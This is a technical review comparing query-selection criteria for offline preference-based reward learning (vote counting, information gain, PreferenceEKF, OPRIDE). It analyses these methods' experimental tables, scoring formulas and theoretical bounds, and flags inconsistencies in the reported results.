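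The main comparison used error-free scripted answers. The smaller maze got 5 random pairs and 5 chosen ones, the larger maze got 5 random and 10 chosen, and HalfCheetah got 50 random and 150 chosen. Each result in the table is averaged over three training runs. A score of 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 matches a random policy.

| Task | Random questions | Vote counting | Information gain |
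|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Larger maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Traffic merging | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |
| Mean | 87.1 | 97.5 | 102.3 |

Vote counting did best on three of the five tasks, information gain on one, and random questions on one. Shin and colleagues recommend vote counting, partly because it "outperforms the random baseline for all 5 tasks". But in their own results, random questions beat vote counting on traffic merging, 110.1 to 89.0.

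Information gain has the highest mean only because of the kitchen. Without that task, the means are about 96 for vote counting, 88 for information gain and 89 for random questions. And the kitchen result is fragile. Shin and colleagues also report interquartile means, which for three runs give the middle run four times the weight of each of the others. By that measure, vote counting leads in the kitchen by 138.5 to 102.8, so one very good run probably lifted information gain's ordinary mean. The two figures for vote counting in the kitchen are also hard to reconcile. No three runs can have a mean of 105.0 and an interquartile mean of 138.5 unless one of them did worse than a random policy. (Vote counting also leads on the mazes and HalfCheetah by this measure, though by at most 5 points over information gain. The interquartile results leave out traffic merging.)

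The tasks that failed the check give a rough idea of the noise. On recordings of an expert HalfCheetah, a constant reward did better than the true one, yet the scores were 104 for random questions, 176 for vote counting and 125 for information gain. This spread of about 70 points is unlikely to come from better questions, since the reward hardly matters on this task. Most of the differences on the five selected tasks are smaller than that.

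Changing the policy learner reversed the ranking on both mazes. With Conservative Q-Learning, another offline algorithm, information gain scored 100 in the smaller maze and 115 in the larger one. Vote counting scored 55 and 33, lower than random questions, which scored 87 and 41.

Shin and colleagues also measured how often the learned reward scored the right segment higher in pairs outside the training data, a test that doesn't depend on the policy learner. After ten rounds, the average over six tasks was 91.2% for vote counting, 90.7% for information gain and 86.1% for random questions. These results support choosing questions over asking random ones, but they hardly distinguish the two criteria. In the larger maze, information gain produced a more accurate reward than vote counting (82% against 78%) but a worse policy in the main comparison.

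They also varied the size of the ensemble on a hopping robot. Going from three models to seven raised the score from 1,025 to 1,116 with vote counting, but only from 1,089 to 1,092 with information gain. One would expect this, since three votes allow only two different scores. But this task also failed the check, and a constant reward scored 1,193, more than any of these.

In the six-person pilot, the networks couldn't retrain fast enough between questions, so each person answered 100 random pairs about the larger maze in advance. Each method then picked 15 of those answers to learn from. Averaged across the six people, random picks scored 119.8, vote counting 117.3 and information gain 116.8, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. When the team pooled all 600 answers, random picks scored 122.5, vote counting 122.6 and information gain 103.6. Shin and colleagues attribute the poor results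 of chosen questions to the small pool, which seems fair, because a method that must pick 15 pairs from 100 can't be very selective.

These results are weak evidence about whether the size of a gap should count. Information gain gives near-ties lower scores to guard against mistakes, but the script never made any. Its lack of a clear win therefore reveals little about how it would perform with people, who do make mistakes on near-ties. If training made the learned rewards large, the two criteria would also have ranked most pairs alike, and much of the difference between their scores would be due to chance.

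### Sampling a hundred networks from a subspace

The second term of information gain depends on how sure each model is, so the criterion needs models whose confidence is realistic. Zhou and Biyik developed a way to get many such models cheaply. (Erdem Bıyık is also the lead author of *Asking Easy Questions*, so this is a test of information gain by one of its advocates.)

An ensemble of 100 networks takes 100 training runs. With a probability distribution over networks, one could sample any number of them, but the distribution is hard to store. For HalfCheetah's 17 inputs, the small network that Zhou and Biyik used has about 5,400 parameters. A Gaussian distribution over these needs a table of about 29 million numbers to record how the parameters vary together.

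Their method, PreferenceEKF, works in a much smaller space. It trains one network on the eight starting answers for 420 steps, saving the parameters along the way. It drops the first 20 snapshots and keeps every second one after that, which leaves 200. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, then extracts 200 directions in which the parameters moved. From then on, the program is limited to networks reachable from the last snapshot along those directions, so the table shrinks to 40,000 numbers.

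An extended Kalman filter, a tool from robotics and signal processing for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements, updates the distribution after each answer. It shifts the centre of the distribution in proportion to the difference between the answer and the predicted probability. Each update uses only the latest answer, whereas the other methods go back over all the earlier ones. To choose the next question, the program draws 100 networks from the distribution and computes the information gain of every pair in the pool. A full run took about a fifth of the time the ensemble needed, and the slowest of the other methods took 13 hours.

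An answer also shifts the filter's estimate less when the predicted gap is large, because the shift is proportional to the slope of the logistic function at the gap predicted by the centre of the distribution. That slope is 0.25 for a gap of 0 and 0.007 for a gap of 5. This isn't a problem for pair B, whose gaps of +5 and −5 average to 0, where the slope is steepest. But the average gap on pair C is 5.5, where the slope is about a sixtieth of its maximum. Nearly all the expected information in C comes from the unlikely answer, which would barely change the estimate. The program may therefore choose some questions for information that its own update mostly discards. Zhou and Biyik repeat the update calculation five times per answer, which may recover part of it.

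They scored each learned reward by the log-likelihood it gave to 3,000 held-out answers, which penalises confident mistakes more than uncertain ones. In their overall results, information gain was the only one of the three criteria that did at least as well as random questions with all five ways of representing uncertainty. They then tested the differences statistically, using the area under each learning curve.

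| How the program represents uncertainty | Advantage of information gain over random questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a Gaussian fitted around one trained network) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Ensembles, which most offline methods use, benefited most from chosen questions. Zhou and Biyik conclude that chosen questions did no better than random ones for their own method, PreferenceEKF. But when both methods used chosen questions, PreferenceEKF still beat the ensemble by 0.05. Subtracting the 0.01 that PreferenceEKF gained from chosen questions suggests that, with random questions, it would beat the ensemble with chosen ones by about 0.04. In these experiments, representing uncertainty better improved results more than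 choosing better questions did.

PreferenceEKF kept its lead when every method used only five networks, so the number of networks doesn't explain it. In a smaller test with three runs, its final log-likelihood was −0.22 with 5 networks and −0.26 with 100 (closer to zero is better), while the ensemble's improved from −0.52 to −0.31. On a simulated walking task, PreferenceEKF was also the best calibrated by one of two measures, meaning that its stated probabilities came closest to how often it was right. The ensemble did best on the other measure, the Brier score.

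Better rewards did not lead to better policies. Zhou and Biyik used the learned rewards to train policies on all 12 datasets, with five runs each. Whichever method had produced the reward, the policies performed about equally well, on par with or slightly below those trained on the true reward. Log-likelihood counts every held-out comparison equally, including those that make no difference to how the robot should act, and information gain has the same indifference. (Some criteria count only information about which policy is best.)

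The simulated answers may also explain why the two groups disagree. Zhou and Biyik, who found that information gain did best, drew their answers from the Bradley-Terry formula, so the answers contained exactly the kind of error that information gain assumes. Shin and colleagues, who found that the other criterion did best, used a script that made no errors.

Experiments with real people's answers have not settled whether chosen questions work better than random ones. Zhou and Biyik repeated their experiment with crowd-sourced preferences for the same kind of tasks. All five methods predicted these preferences poorly, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the crowd held conflicting preferences, which a distribution with a single peak can't represent. Shin and colleagues' pilot avoided that problem when it trained on one person's answers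 at a time, but random questions still did slightly better.

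## The difference of value differences

In *OPRIDE*, Yang and colleagues score a pair by the size of the disagreement, which, unlike information gain, has no upper limit. They measure it in value, which accounts for what comes after a segment ends, instead of in the rewards along the segment.

For two segments, 1 and 2, and two models, i and j, the score is

|(V_i(1) − V_j(1)) − (V_i(2) − V_j(2))|,

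where V_i(1) is the value that model i gives to segment 1. The program asks about the pair with the highest score. Swapping the two middle terms gives

|(V_i(1) − V_i(2)) − (V_j(1) − V_j(2))|.

Each bracket now holds one model's predicted gap, so the score is the absolute difference between the two gaps, |Δ_i − Δ_j|. With two models, this is twice the standard deviation of the raw gaps, so it ranks pairs in the same order as the variance of those gaps.

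Adding a constant to one model's values doesn't change the score. In the earlier maze example, one model has +2 for the goal and the other has −2 for the puddle. If the robot takes the best route, every square short of the goal is worth 2 under the goal model and 0 under the puddle model. The values differ by 2 on all these squares, so any pair of them scores 0. This is correct because each model values these squares equally. Multiplying one model's values by a constant does change the score, because it scales the differences between that model's values but not the other's.

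The original form of the formula also allows a shortcut that Yang and colleagues don't mention. Each segment has a single number, V_i − V_j, and the best pair is always the segments with the highest and lowest numbers. With 1,000 segments, the program does 1,000 subtractions instead of searching through 499,500 pairs.

### How OPRIDE picks a question

The program starts with unlabelled recordings and no answers. For each question, it goes through four steps:

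1. It trains several reward models on the answers so far, giving each model its own resampled set.
2. It labels the recordings with each model's rewards and trains a separate value function on each set of labels.
3. It scores the pairs and shows the person the one with the highest score.
4. It adds the answer to the data and starts again.

The value functions come from implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that learns only from recorded actions and gives more weight to those that turned out well. It doesn't need to estimate the value of unrecorded actions.

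Yang and colleagues use segments of 50 steps and two reward models that share every layer of a network except the last. In the published procedure, the models have no training data before the first question, so they can differ only in their random starting weights, and the choice of that question is close to arbitrary. After one answer, resampling still gives both models the same data.

Retraining the value functions takes 10,000 steps for the first question, 20,000 for the second and so on up to 100,000 for the tenth, or 550,000 in total. A run with two models takes about an hour on one graphics card, including policy training. Using ten models instead adds only 6 to 18 minutes because they share most of the network. The person still has to wait between questions while the value functions retrain.

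After the last answer, the program averages the reward models, labels the recordings with the result and trains the final policy. (OPRIDE also lowers the discount factor where value estimates vary most, but this affects the policy and not the choice of questions.)

### Size instead of sign, value instead of reward

OPRIDE differs from vote counting in two ways. It measures a distance instead of counting votes, and it uses values instead of predicted returns. A program could adopt either change alone, by measuring the distance between two predicted returns or by counting votes on which segment has the higher value.

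Keeping the size of the gaps helps in a small ensemble. With two models, counting votes would produce so many ties that nearly all the ranking would be left to chance, whereas the difference between the two models' gaps gives almost every pair its own score.

The argument for using value is that a policy doesn't need an accurate reward everywhere. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that choosing questions to improve the reward model overall doesn't necessarily improve the policy. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with four actions. Two of them, a1 and a2, end the run and have immediate rewards that could lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The other two, a3 and a4, have an immediate reward of exactly 0 but lead to states with a high return.

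The paper gives no further numbers. Suppose the high return is 10 and that two models fill in the rest as follows.

| Action | Immediate reward, model 1 | Immediate reward, model 2 | Return afterwards, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| a2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| a3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| a4 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Comparing a1 with a2 on immediate rewards gives gaps of +2 and −2. No other pair has a larger distance between its gaps or a higher information gain. But the answer is useless because the robot will never choose a1 or a2, whichever is better. It can get 10 from a3 or a4 and at most 1 from a1 or a2.

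Scoring by value removes this question if the program uses state values, but not if it uses action values. The value of the starting state is calculated assuming that the robot acts well from there on, so it is 10 under both models and doesn't include the disputed rewards of a1 and a2. Comparing a1 with a2 therefore scores 0. An action's value includes its immediate reward, so with action values the comparison still scores 4.

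OPRIDE's formula applies state values to whole segments, but the paper doesn't explain how to turn the values of 50 states into one number. In the proof, Yang and colleagues equate a trajectory's value with its return, which would bring the disputed rewards back in. Bad actions also keep some influence in IQL, because its state value is an average over the recorded actions, weighted towards the better ones. The example makes a good case for ignoring behaviour that no sensible policy would choose, but replacing R with V only partly achieves this.

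Value does help when the models disagree about future returns. Suppose model 1 expects a return of 12 after a3 and 8 after a4, while model 2 expects the reverse. The immediate rewards are all 0, so a criterion based only on them would give no reason to compare the two actions. The value gaps are +4 and −4, so the score is 8, and the correct answer would determine which action to take.

But the person's answer may not contain that information. OPRIDE chooses a pair by value, then fits its reward models to the answer with the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses the return of the recorded segment. If the segments end before the rewards the models disagree about, both models give each segment a 50% chance of being preferred, and a person who judges only the steps shown will answer at random. A person who judges where each segment leads can give an informative answer, but the training then attributes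 the preference to the steps in the segment. Longer segments would reduce this mismatch, which Yang and colleagues don't address.

### Scoring the four test pairs

The four pairs used earlier can serve again, with their gaps now read as gaps in value.

| Pair | Predicted gaps | Vote score | Information gain (nats) | Distance between gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1, −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
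| B | +5, −5 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 10 |
| C | +10, +1 | 0 | 0.10 | 9 |
| D | +20, +10 | 0 | 0.00002 | 10 |

Pair A, which tied for first under vote counting, drops to last, so the criterion works if the aim is to avoid near-ties. But B now ties with D, a pair on which both models are practically certain of the same answer. If D's gaps were +60 and +40, the program would ask about D before B.

Pair D is pair B with 15 added to both gaps. If D's second segment were replaced with one that both models rate 15 higher, the gaps would become +5 and −5, as in B. The score would stay at 10, because the models still disagree by 10 about how good the first segment is. But only the comparison with the better second segment lets the person's choice reveal which model is right, and its information gain is tens of thousands of times higher.

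The tie between B and D is a flaw because OPRIDE's questions only ask which segment is better. The disagreement over D can still matter: if reaching the first segment's outcome means giving up 15 somewhere else, the robot's best choice depends on whether the advantage is 10 or 20. D would also be a good question if people answered with a number. When an answer measures the gap directly, with an error of constant size, the distance between two predictions determines how well the answer separates them.

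Comparing the score with information gain shows exactly what is missing. When two models' gaps lie close together, so that both predict about the same probability P of the person choosing the first segment, the information gain is approximately

P(1−P) · (Δ_i − Δ_j)² / 8.

Ranking by distance keeps the squared term but drops P(1−P), which is 0.25 for evenly matched segments and about 0.00005 at a gap of 10.

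Yang and colleagues present the criterion as a way to maximise information gain, which they treat as equivalent to shrinking the diameter of a set of candidate rewards. They define this diameter as the largest difference of value differences that any two of the rewards produce on any two policies. Pair D is a counterexample when the answer is a choice between two segments, because it has the joint highest score of the four pairs but the lowest information gain. Asking about the pair on which the candidate rewards disagree most may therefore do little to narrow the disagreement.

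### When one model's rewards are larger

If training doubles every model's rewards, every distance also doubles and the ranking stays the same. This is an advantage over information gain and the variance of probabilities, which both approach vote counting as rewards grow. However, differences in scale between the models can distort the ranking.

| Pair | Score with the gaps as given | Score if model 1's gaps halve | Score if model 1's gaps double |
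|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| B | 10 | 7.5 | 15 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 19 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 30 |

Halving model 1's gaps moves D from joint first to last, and doubling them puts D far ahead of B, even though the votes stay the same in both cases.

In the extreme case, model 1's values are exactly twice model 2's. The models then agree on the winner of every comparison, and a pair's score is the size of model 2's gap. The program therefore asks for a comparison between the best recording and the worst, because that pair has the widest gap. The answer won't correct the mismatch between the models. At a gap of 10, the expected answer produces a loss of about 0.00005, so the models barely change, and a similar pair can score highest next time.

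It is hard to say how often this happens. The two models share training settings and most of a network, which should keep their scales similar. But consistent answers barely limit the size of a reward, and with ten answers or fewer, the models' resampled sets can differ considerably. Yang and colleagues describe no step that brings the models to a common scale. Dividing by each model's typical gap, as described earlier, would be a safeguard that requires little extra computation.

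Models can also disagree about values in a way that no comparison can settle. All of OPRIDE's segments have the same length, so adding 1 to the reward of every step raises both returns in a pair equally and leaves the predicted answer unchanged. But values can shift by different amounts if runs end at different times. In the maze, K is two steps from the goal and the puddle is one, so for a robot heading straight there, the extra reward raises the value of K by 2 and that of the puddle by 1. Two models that differ only in this constant fit every possible answer equally well, but the distance between their value gaps is not zero. The program would count this as uncertainty and could use questions on it without reducing it.

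### Comparing only policies that could be best

The version of OPRIDE that Yang and colleagues analyse mathematically would not select D. It compares whole policies, and only those that might be the best.

The method first keeps every return function whose predicted gaps on the earlier questions stay close enough to those of the best-fitting function. For each of these, it finds the policy that would be best if that function were right, judging policies pessimistically, by the lowest value consistent with the recordings. It then chooses two of these possibly optimal policies and two of the return functions so that the difference of value differences is as large as possible. Finally, it runs each of the two policies once and asks the person to compare the results.

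Yang and colleagues describe the chosen policies as a pair in which each is strongly preferred under one of the two functions. This is because the score for two policies π and π′ can be written as π's largest advantage over π′ under any remaining return function, minus its smallest. Since π is in the set, some function ranks it at the top, so its advantage under that function is at least 0. Since π′ is also in the set, π's advantage is at most 0 under some function. The largest advantage therefore can't be negative, and the smallest can't be positive. In D, both are strongly positive, which would require the set to contain a policy that is never the best. The same rule removes a1 and a2 from the four-action example, because no policy that takes them is best under either model.

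The argument shows at most that the two gaps have opposite signs, not that both preferences are strong. Gaps of +10 and 0 give a score of 10, the same as +5 and −5, but the expected information is 0.22 nats instead of 0.65. The question with gaps of +10 and 0 is still far better than D.

An earlier theoretical method, from *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022), also restricts the comparison to policies that no other policy clearly beats. But it measures disagreement about the answer as a difference between predicted probabilities, which gives it a second protection against pairs like D. It also adds a term for uncertainty about how the environment behaves. On the four test pairs, the differences in probability are 0.05 for A, 0.99 for B, 0.27 for C and 0.00005 for D, so D would come last even if the method considered every policy.

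OPRIDE's practical formula has neither protection. It measures distance in value, which has no upper limit, and it searches all recorded segments without checking whether a good policy could have produced them. Some simplification was unavoidable because nobody can list every neural network that fits ten answers and compute the best policy for each. Chen and colleagues likewise call their algorithm computationally inefficient.

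A program could restore part of the restriction by considering only pairs on which the two models disagree about the winner. A would keep its score of 0.2 and B its score of 10, while C and D would drop to 0. The program would then lose C, which has a fair chance of producing a surprising answer. If it measured the difference in probabilities instead, it would keep C and still reject D, but it would again depend on the overall scale of the rewards.

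### What the theory guarantees

For the version that compares policies, Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the final policy can be than the best one. The final policy is an average of all the policies that the program compared. Its expected shortfall in return is at most of the order of

√[C† log(N|Q||Π|) / (N(1−γ)²)] + √[κ d log(K|ΔR|) / (K(1−γ))].

The part before the plus sign is the offline error, which comes from the limited set of recordings. N is the size of the dataset, and |Q| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate value functions and policies. C† is a coverage coefficient that grows when the best policy visits situations the recordings rarely contain. The quantity 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter, which is 100 for the discount factor of 0.99 that OPRIDE uses. Apart from the slowly growing logarithm, four times as much data halves this error.

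The term after the plus sign is the preference error, which comes from having only K answers. Quadrupling the number of answers roughly halves it. |ΔR| is the number of candidate functions for the difference in return between two trajectories. The letter d stands for the Eluder dimension of these functions, which is the length of the longest sequence of questions in which each answer could still surprise someone who knew all the earlier ones. If the return is a weighted sum of a few features, d is roughly the number of features.

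The theorem supports exploring among possibly optimal policies, but it doesn't show that replacing rewards with values saves questions. As a theoretical reason to choose questions by value, Yang and colleagues argue that the Eluder dimension is often much smaller for optimal value functions than for rewards. However, the bound uses the dimension of differences in return.

The remaining constant, κ, carries the cost of learning from choices between two options. If no return exceeds R_max in either direction, two returns can differ by at most 2R_max, and

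κ = 1/σ′(2R_max),

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. Since the slope at a gap x is 1/(e^x + 2 + e^(−x)), κ grows exponentially with the range of returns.

| R_max | Widest possible gap | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 57 |
| 3 | 6 | 405 |
| 5 | 10 | about 22,000 |
| 10 | 20 | about 485 million |

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains where this growth comes from. The learner estimates the probability of a preference from the answers, then has to convert it into a difference in reward. The conversion divides any error in the probability by the slope of the logistic function, so a tiny error becomes a large error in the reward where the curve is nearly flat.

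The slope of the logistic function is P(1−P), the factor that distinguishes information gain from the distance between gaps. So κ is the reciprocal of that factor for the most lopsided pair possible. At R_max = 5, the widest possible gap is 10, which is also the smaller of the two gaps on D. A proof that has to cover every possible pair treats each question as if it were as uninformative as that one.

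To keep the preference error constant, K has to grow in proportion to κ. Going from R_max = 1 to R_max = 5 therefore takes about 2,300 times as many questions, even ignoring the logarithm. The paper's own set-up makes the constant absurdly large. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and segments of 50 steps, a return can reach 39.5, which makes κ about 10^34. Most pairs have much smaller gaps than that, so the method can do far better than its bound. But the bound can't explain why ten questions should be enough. (The constant appears in the main theorem and partway through its proof, then disappears from the appendix's restatement without any step that would remove it.)

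The exponential growth reflects a real difficulty as well as the method of proof. Chen and colleagues point out that if a learner keeps comparing its current behaviour with something much worse, the current behaviour nearly always wins, and the answers provide little information about how to improve it. Their algorithm for language models repeatedly replaces the source of the weaker response with a better policy to keep the two responses closely matched. Under their assumptions, the number of answers it needs grows with the seventh power of the reward range instead of exponentially. An offline program can't generate better behaviour for comparison, but it can look for well-matched pairs in the recordings, although OPRIDE's score doesn't favour them.

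The main theorem also assumes that the program can run the two policies it has chosen, which is impossible offline. For questions that come entirely from the dataset, Yang and colleagues add a third term to the bound:

√[C log(N|ΔR|) / (N(1−γ))].

C is the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the best policy visits a state and how often the state occurs in the dataset. Suppose the best policy spends 10% of its time in a state that makes up 0.1% of the dataset. Then C is at least 100, and this term is at least ten times as large as it would be with perfect coverage. K doesn't appear in the term, so asking more questions can't reduce it. If the dataset lacks the behaviours that would separate the remaining candidates, the person never gets to compare those behaviours. Yang and colleagues omit the proof of this term, saying that it follows standard offline results.

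*Preference Elicitation* (2024) proposes avoiding this limit by learning a model of the environment from the recordings and having people compare simulated runs instead of recorded ones. The simulated runs can show behaviour that nobody recorded, but the simulation's accuracy limits how useful people's answers are.

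## What the experiments on value differences show

According to Yang and colleagues, about ten questions are usually enough for reasonable performance. Their theory can't support that figure, so the evidence for it comes from their experiments. OPRIDE had the best average score in every group of tasks they tried, often by a wide margin. But the choice of questions is only one of several ways it differs from the other methods.

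### Ten questions per task

Most experiments use Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm pushes, pulls, opens or inserts something. The team made 1,000 recordings for each task. In 50, a hand-written controller performs the task with some random noise in its actions. In the other 950, the same noisy controller takes a random action 80% of the time. The team also used AntMaze, a standard set of recordings of a four-legged robot in mazes, after removing the rewards.

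A script gave each method ten answers per task, and the paper doesn't mention any errors in them. Each method then trained its policy with IQL on five random seeds. On the scale below, a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100.

| How the method picks questions | Meta-World, ten tasks | Meta-World, all 24 tasks | AntMaze, six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote counting | 30.4 | 32.9 | 27.1 |
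| At random (Preference Transformer) | 31.4 | 35.6 | 50.4 |
| IDRL | 57.0 | 52.5 | 52.8 |
| OPRIDE | 65.3 | 61.3 | 56.8 |

Preference Transformer is an earlier method that fits the reward with a transformer network, and OPRIDE builds on its code. Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) selects questions whose answers should reveal which policy is best.

Yang and colleagues report a ten-task average of 65.3 for OPRIDE, but the ten scores listed above it average 67.3. Averaging the appendix scores for 24 tasks gives OPRIDE a smaller lead over vote counting, 28 points compared with 35 on the ten tasks, but OPRIDE still scores higher on 21 of the 24.

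On AntMaze, vote counting's average is low mainly because it scored 0 on the two medium-sized mazes, where random questions scored 63.5. OPRIDE leads random questions by only about 6 points and IDRL by 4. Those margins are small for five runs, given that OPRIDE's score on one of the large mazes is 27.5 ± 12.5.

OPRIDE also had the highest average score in nine tests with simulated walking robots and a kitchen, with 66.1 compared with 60.9 for random questions and 58.6 for vote counting. These tests are weak evidence about how to choose questions, because every hopper and HalfCheetah dataset among them had failed Shin and colleagues' check of whether the reward matters.

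### Learned rewards that did worse than zero

Yang and colleagues ran a similar check on seven Meta-World tasks. They trained policies with every reward set to zero, with random rewards, and with the true rewards multiplied by −1.

| Task | All rewards zero | Vote counting | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee-push | 7.6 | 1.7 | 59.4 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 8.4 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 16.4 | 50.3 |
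| Push | 57.5 | 10.6 | 59.1 |
| Push-wall | 81.9 | 7.4 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 34.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 6.8 | 78.5 |
| Mean | 36.7 | 12.2 | 60.2 |

The paper compares these controls only with OPRIDE. The vote-counting scores come from its full list of results, and they put the headline in a different light. On six of the seven tasks, vote counting did worse than a policy trained with no reward information at all. Its average is even below the 17.8 that the reversed rewards achieved. (Random rewards averaged 36.2.)

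OPRIDE scored 48 points higher than vote counting on these tasks, but only 23.5 points higher on average than zero rewards. About half of its lead therefore comes from the baseline's learned reward, which made performance worse than zero rewards did. On push, OPRIDE gained only 1.6 points over zero rewards.

Choosing questions at random also did worse than the zero-reward baseline, averaging 26.9, so vote counting can't be the whole problem. A reward model fitted to ten answers can evidently mislead a policy whether the questions are chosen by vote counting or at random.

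### A lower discount factor for doubtful steps

Yang and colleagues blame overoptimisation, in which the reward model overestimates the reward in some places and training steers the policy towards them. OPRIDE therefore has a second component, variance-based discount scheduling, which it applies after the last question.

For each recorded step, the program computes how much the action values differ between the models. In the 30% of steps in each batch where they differ most, it lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7. Suppose a step leads to a state worth 10. That state normally adds 9.9 to the step's value, but with the lower factor it adds only 7. If two such steps in a row lead to the state, it adds only 4.9 to the value of the first. The policy becomes less likely to take a route whose estimated value differs widely between the models.

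The lower factor makes the policy more cautious only if values are positive. If the state is worth −10, its contribution changes from −9.9 to −7, and the doubtful step looks better than before. The paper's theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but comparisons between segments of equal length don't fix the zero point of a learned reward, so something else in training has to keep the values positive.

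Scheduling can help even when the questions are random, raising the average on seven Meta-World tasks from 45.8 to 58.1. With OPRIDE's questions, a smoother version that gradually lowers the discount factor as the variance rises worked as well as the 30% cut-off (83.6 against 83.5). In the headline comparison, vote counting and IDRL ran on their own published code, apparently without scheduling, so part of their deficit is unrelated to their questions.

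### The same discounting for every criterion

An ablation on those seven tasks removes this advantage by giving every criterion the same scheduling.

| Task | Random questions | Disagreement | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin-picking | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Button-press-wall | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Door-close | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Faucet-close | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Peg-insert-side | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
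| Reach | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Sweep | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Mean | 58.1 | 56.8 | 83.5 |

This is the best evidence in the paper that OPRIDE selects better questions. It beats random selection on every task, while selecting by disagreement does no better than random on average, as in Zhou and Biyik's offline tests.

Peg-insert-side and sweep account for about two thirds of the gain over random questions. On the other five tasks, OPRIDE averages 85.4, compared with 72.8 for random questions and 73.9 for disagreement. This improvement is still useful, but it is about half the average improvement across all seven tasks.

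Changing the learning method, without any special choice of questions, also raised scores sharply on those two tasks. Yang and colleagues tested Inverse Preference Learning and Contrastive Preference Learning, which derive a policy from comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. Both scored about 54 on peg-insert-side and 69 on sweep, compared with 16.8 and 8.0 for Preference Transformer. The team attributes the improvement to dropping the reward model. Across the ten headline tasks, the two methods averaged about 56, close to IDRL's 57. Methods that don't choose their questions specially can therefore achieve much of OPRIDE's lead over vote counting.

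The ablation leaves out IDRL, which averaged 72.8 on these seven tasks in its original form. If scheduling raised that score by 12 points, as it did for random questions, IDRL would match OPRIDE. Nobody knows whether scheduling would help IDRL that much, so the ablation can't show that value differences beat other criteria that take the policy into account.

The results also depend on how well the team tuned the scheduling. Yang and colleagues call performance robust to the choice of the lower discount factor, but the average over the four tasks they tested moves a good deal:

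| Lower discount factor | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRIDE's mean over four tasks | 74.1 | 78.3 | 84.7 | 76.8 | 72.6 | 71.0 |

With a discount factor of 0.7, random questions average 70.2 on the same four tasks, and questions chosen by disagreement average 70.7. OPRIDE's questions do about as well with a factor of 0.95. On these tasks, then, a poor discount factor cancels the gain from better questions.

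The setting of 0.7 was the best of the six tested on each of the four tasks, and the 30% cut-off was the best of the five tested. The paper reports no similar tuning for choosing questions at random or by disagreement, so the ablation may compare a tuned method with untuned ones. Tuning would need to have a very large effect to explain the results on peg-insert-side and sweep, which are not among the four tasks.

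An obvious test would be to keep OPRIDE's questions and remove the scheduling. The closest result in the paper is an appendix table for a version of OPRIDE that penalises uncertain rewards instead of lowering the discount factor. This version averages 46.6, but all seven scores, including the ± figures, match the main ablation's scores for *random* questions with a reward penalty, so they probably don't come from OPRIDE's questions.

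### One set of scores under two names

A similar duplication affects the most important comparison here. Finding out whether OPRIDE gains from measuring size or from using values requires making each change on its own.

In the main ablation, the competing criterion is called "Disagreement". In an appendix ablation meant to show that values are a better basis for questions than rewards, it is called "Reward Difference", which suggests that it measures the size of the difference in rewards. The scores for the two criteria are identical on all seven tasks, down to the ± figures (bin-picking, for example, is 78.5 ± 17.8 in both). Two separate experiments would not produce such a match, so either one of the labels is wrong or someone copied the wrong numbers.

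If the scores come from vote counting, the paper never tested the size of reward gaps. The increase from 56.8 to 83.5 could come from size, value, or both.

If the reported scores come from reward differences, measuring the size of those differences did not help a reward-based criterion, which scored 56.8 against 58.1 for random questions. OPRIDE's gain would then depend on using value instead of reward. However, no experiment combined vote counting with OPRIDE's scheduling, so it is unclear whether votes on value would have worked as well as distances.

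The number of models also matters, but the paper doesn't give it for this ablation. With only two models, vote counting would make most of its choices at random, so it wouldn't be surprising if it did about as well as asking random questions.

Yang and colleagues presented OPRIDE at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. They said they would publish their code after acceptance, but as of October 2026 there seems to be no public copy and no independent replication. The code would probably show which criterion produced the duplicated scores.

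### How many questions did the baseline choose?

In the main comparison, the vote-counting baseline used seven models and OPRIDE used two. This should favour vote counting, but the way the baseline used its ten questions may have put it at a disadvantage.

Yang and colleagues write that each "ensemble" starts with one random question, followed by three rounds with one chosen question each, "making a total of 10 queries", but those numbers add up to four. If "ensemble" means each of the seven models, with a random question of its own, the total is 7 + 3 = 10, and only three of the ten questions would have been chosen by vote. If each round added three questions instead of one, the total is 1 + 9 = 10, and nine would have been chosen by vote. The description fits the first reading better but doesn't rule out the second.

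The baseline had very few answers to learn from when it began counting votes. After one answer, the votes would mostly reflect the models' random starting weights. Shin and colleagues started with five random answers even in the mazes. On HalfCheetah, they found that vote counting had a smaller advantage over random questions with 25 initial answers than with 50. They suspect that 25 were too few to train an ensemble that can estimate disagreement.

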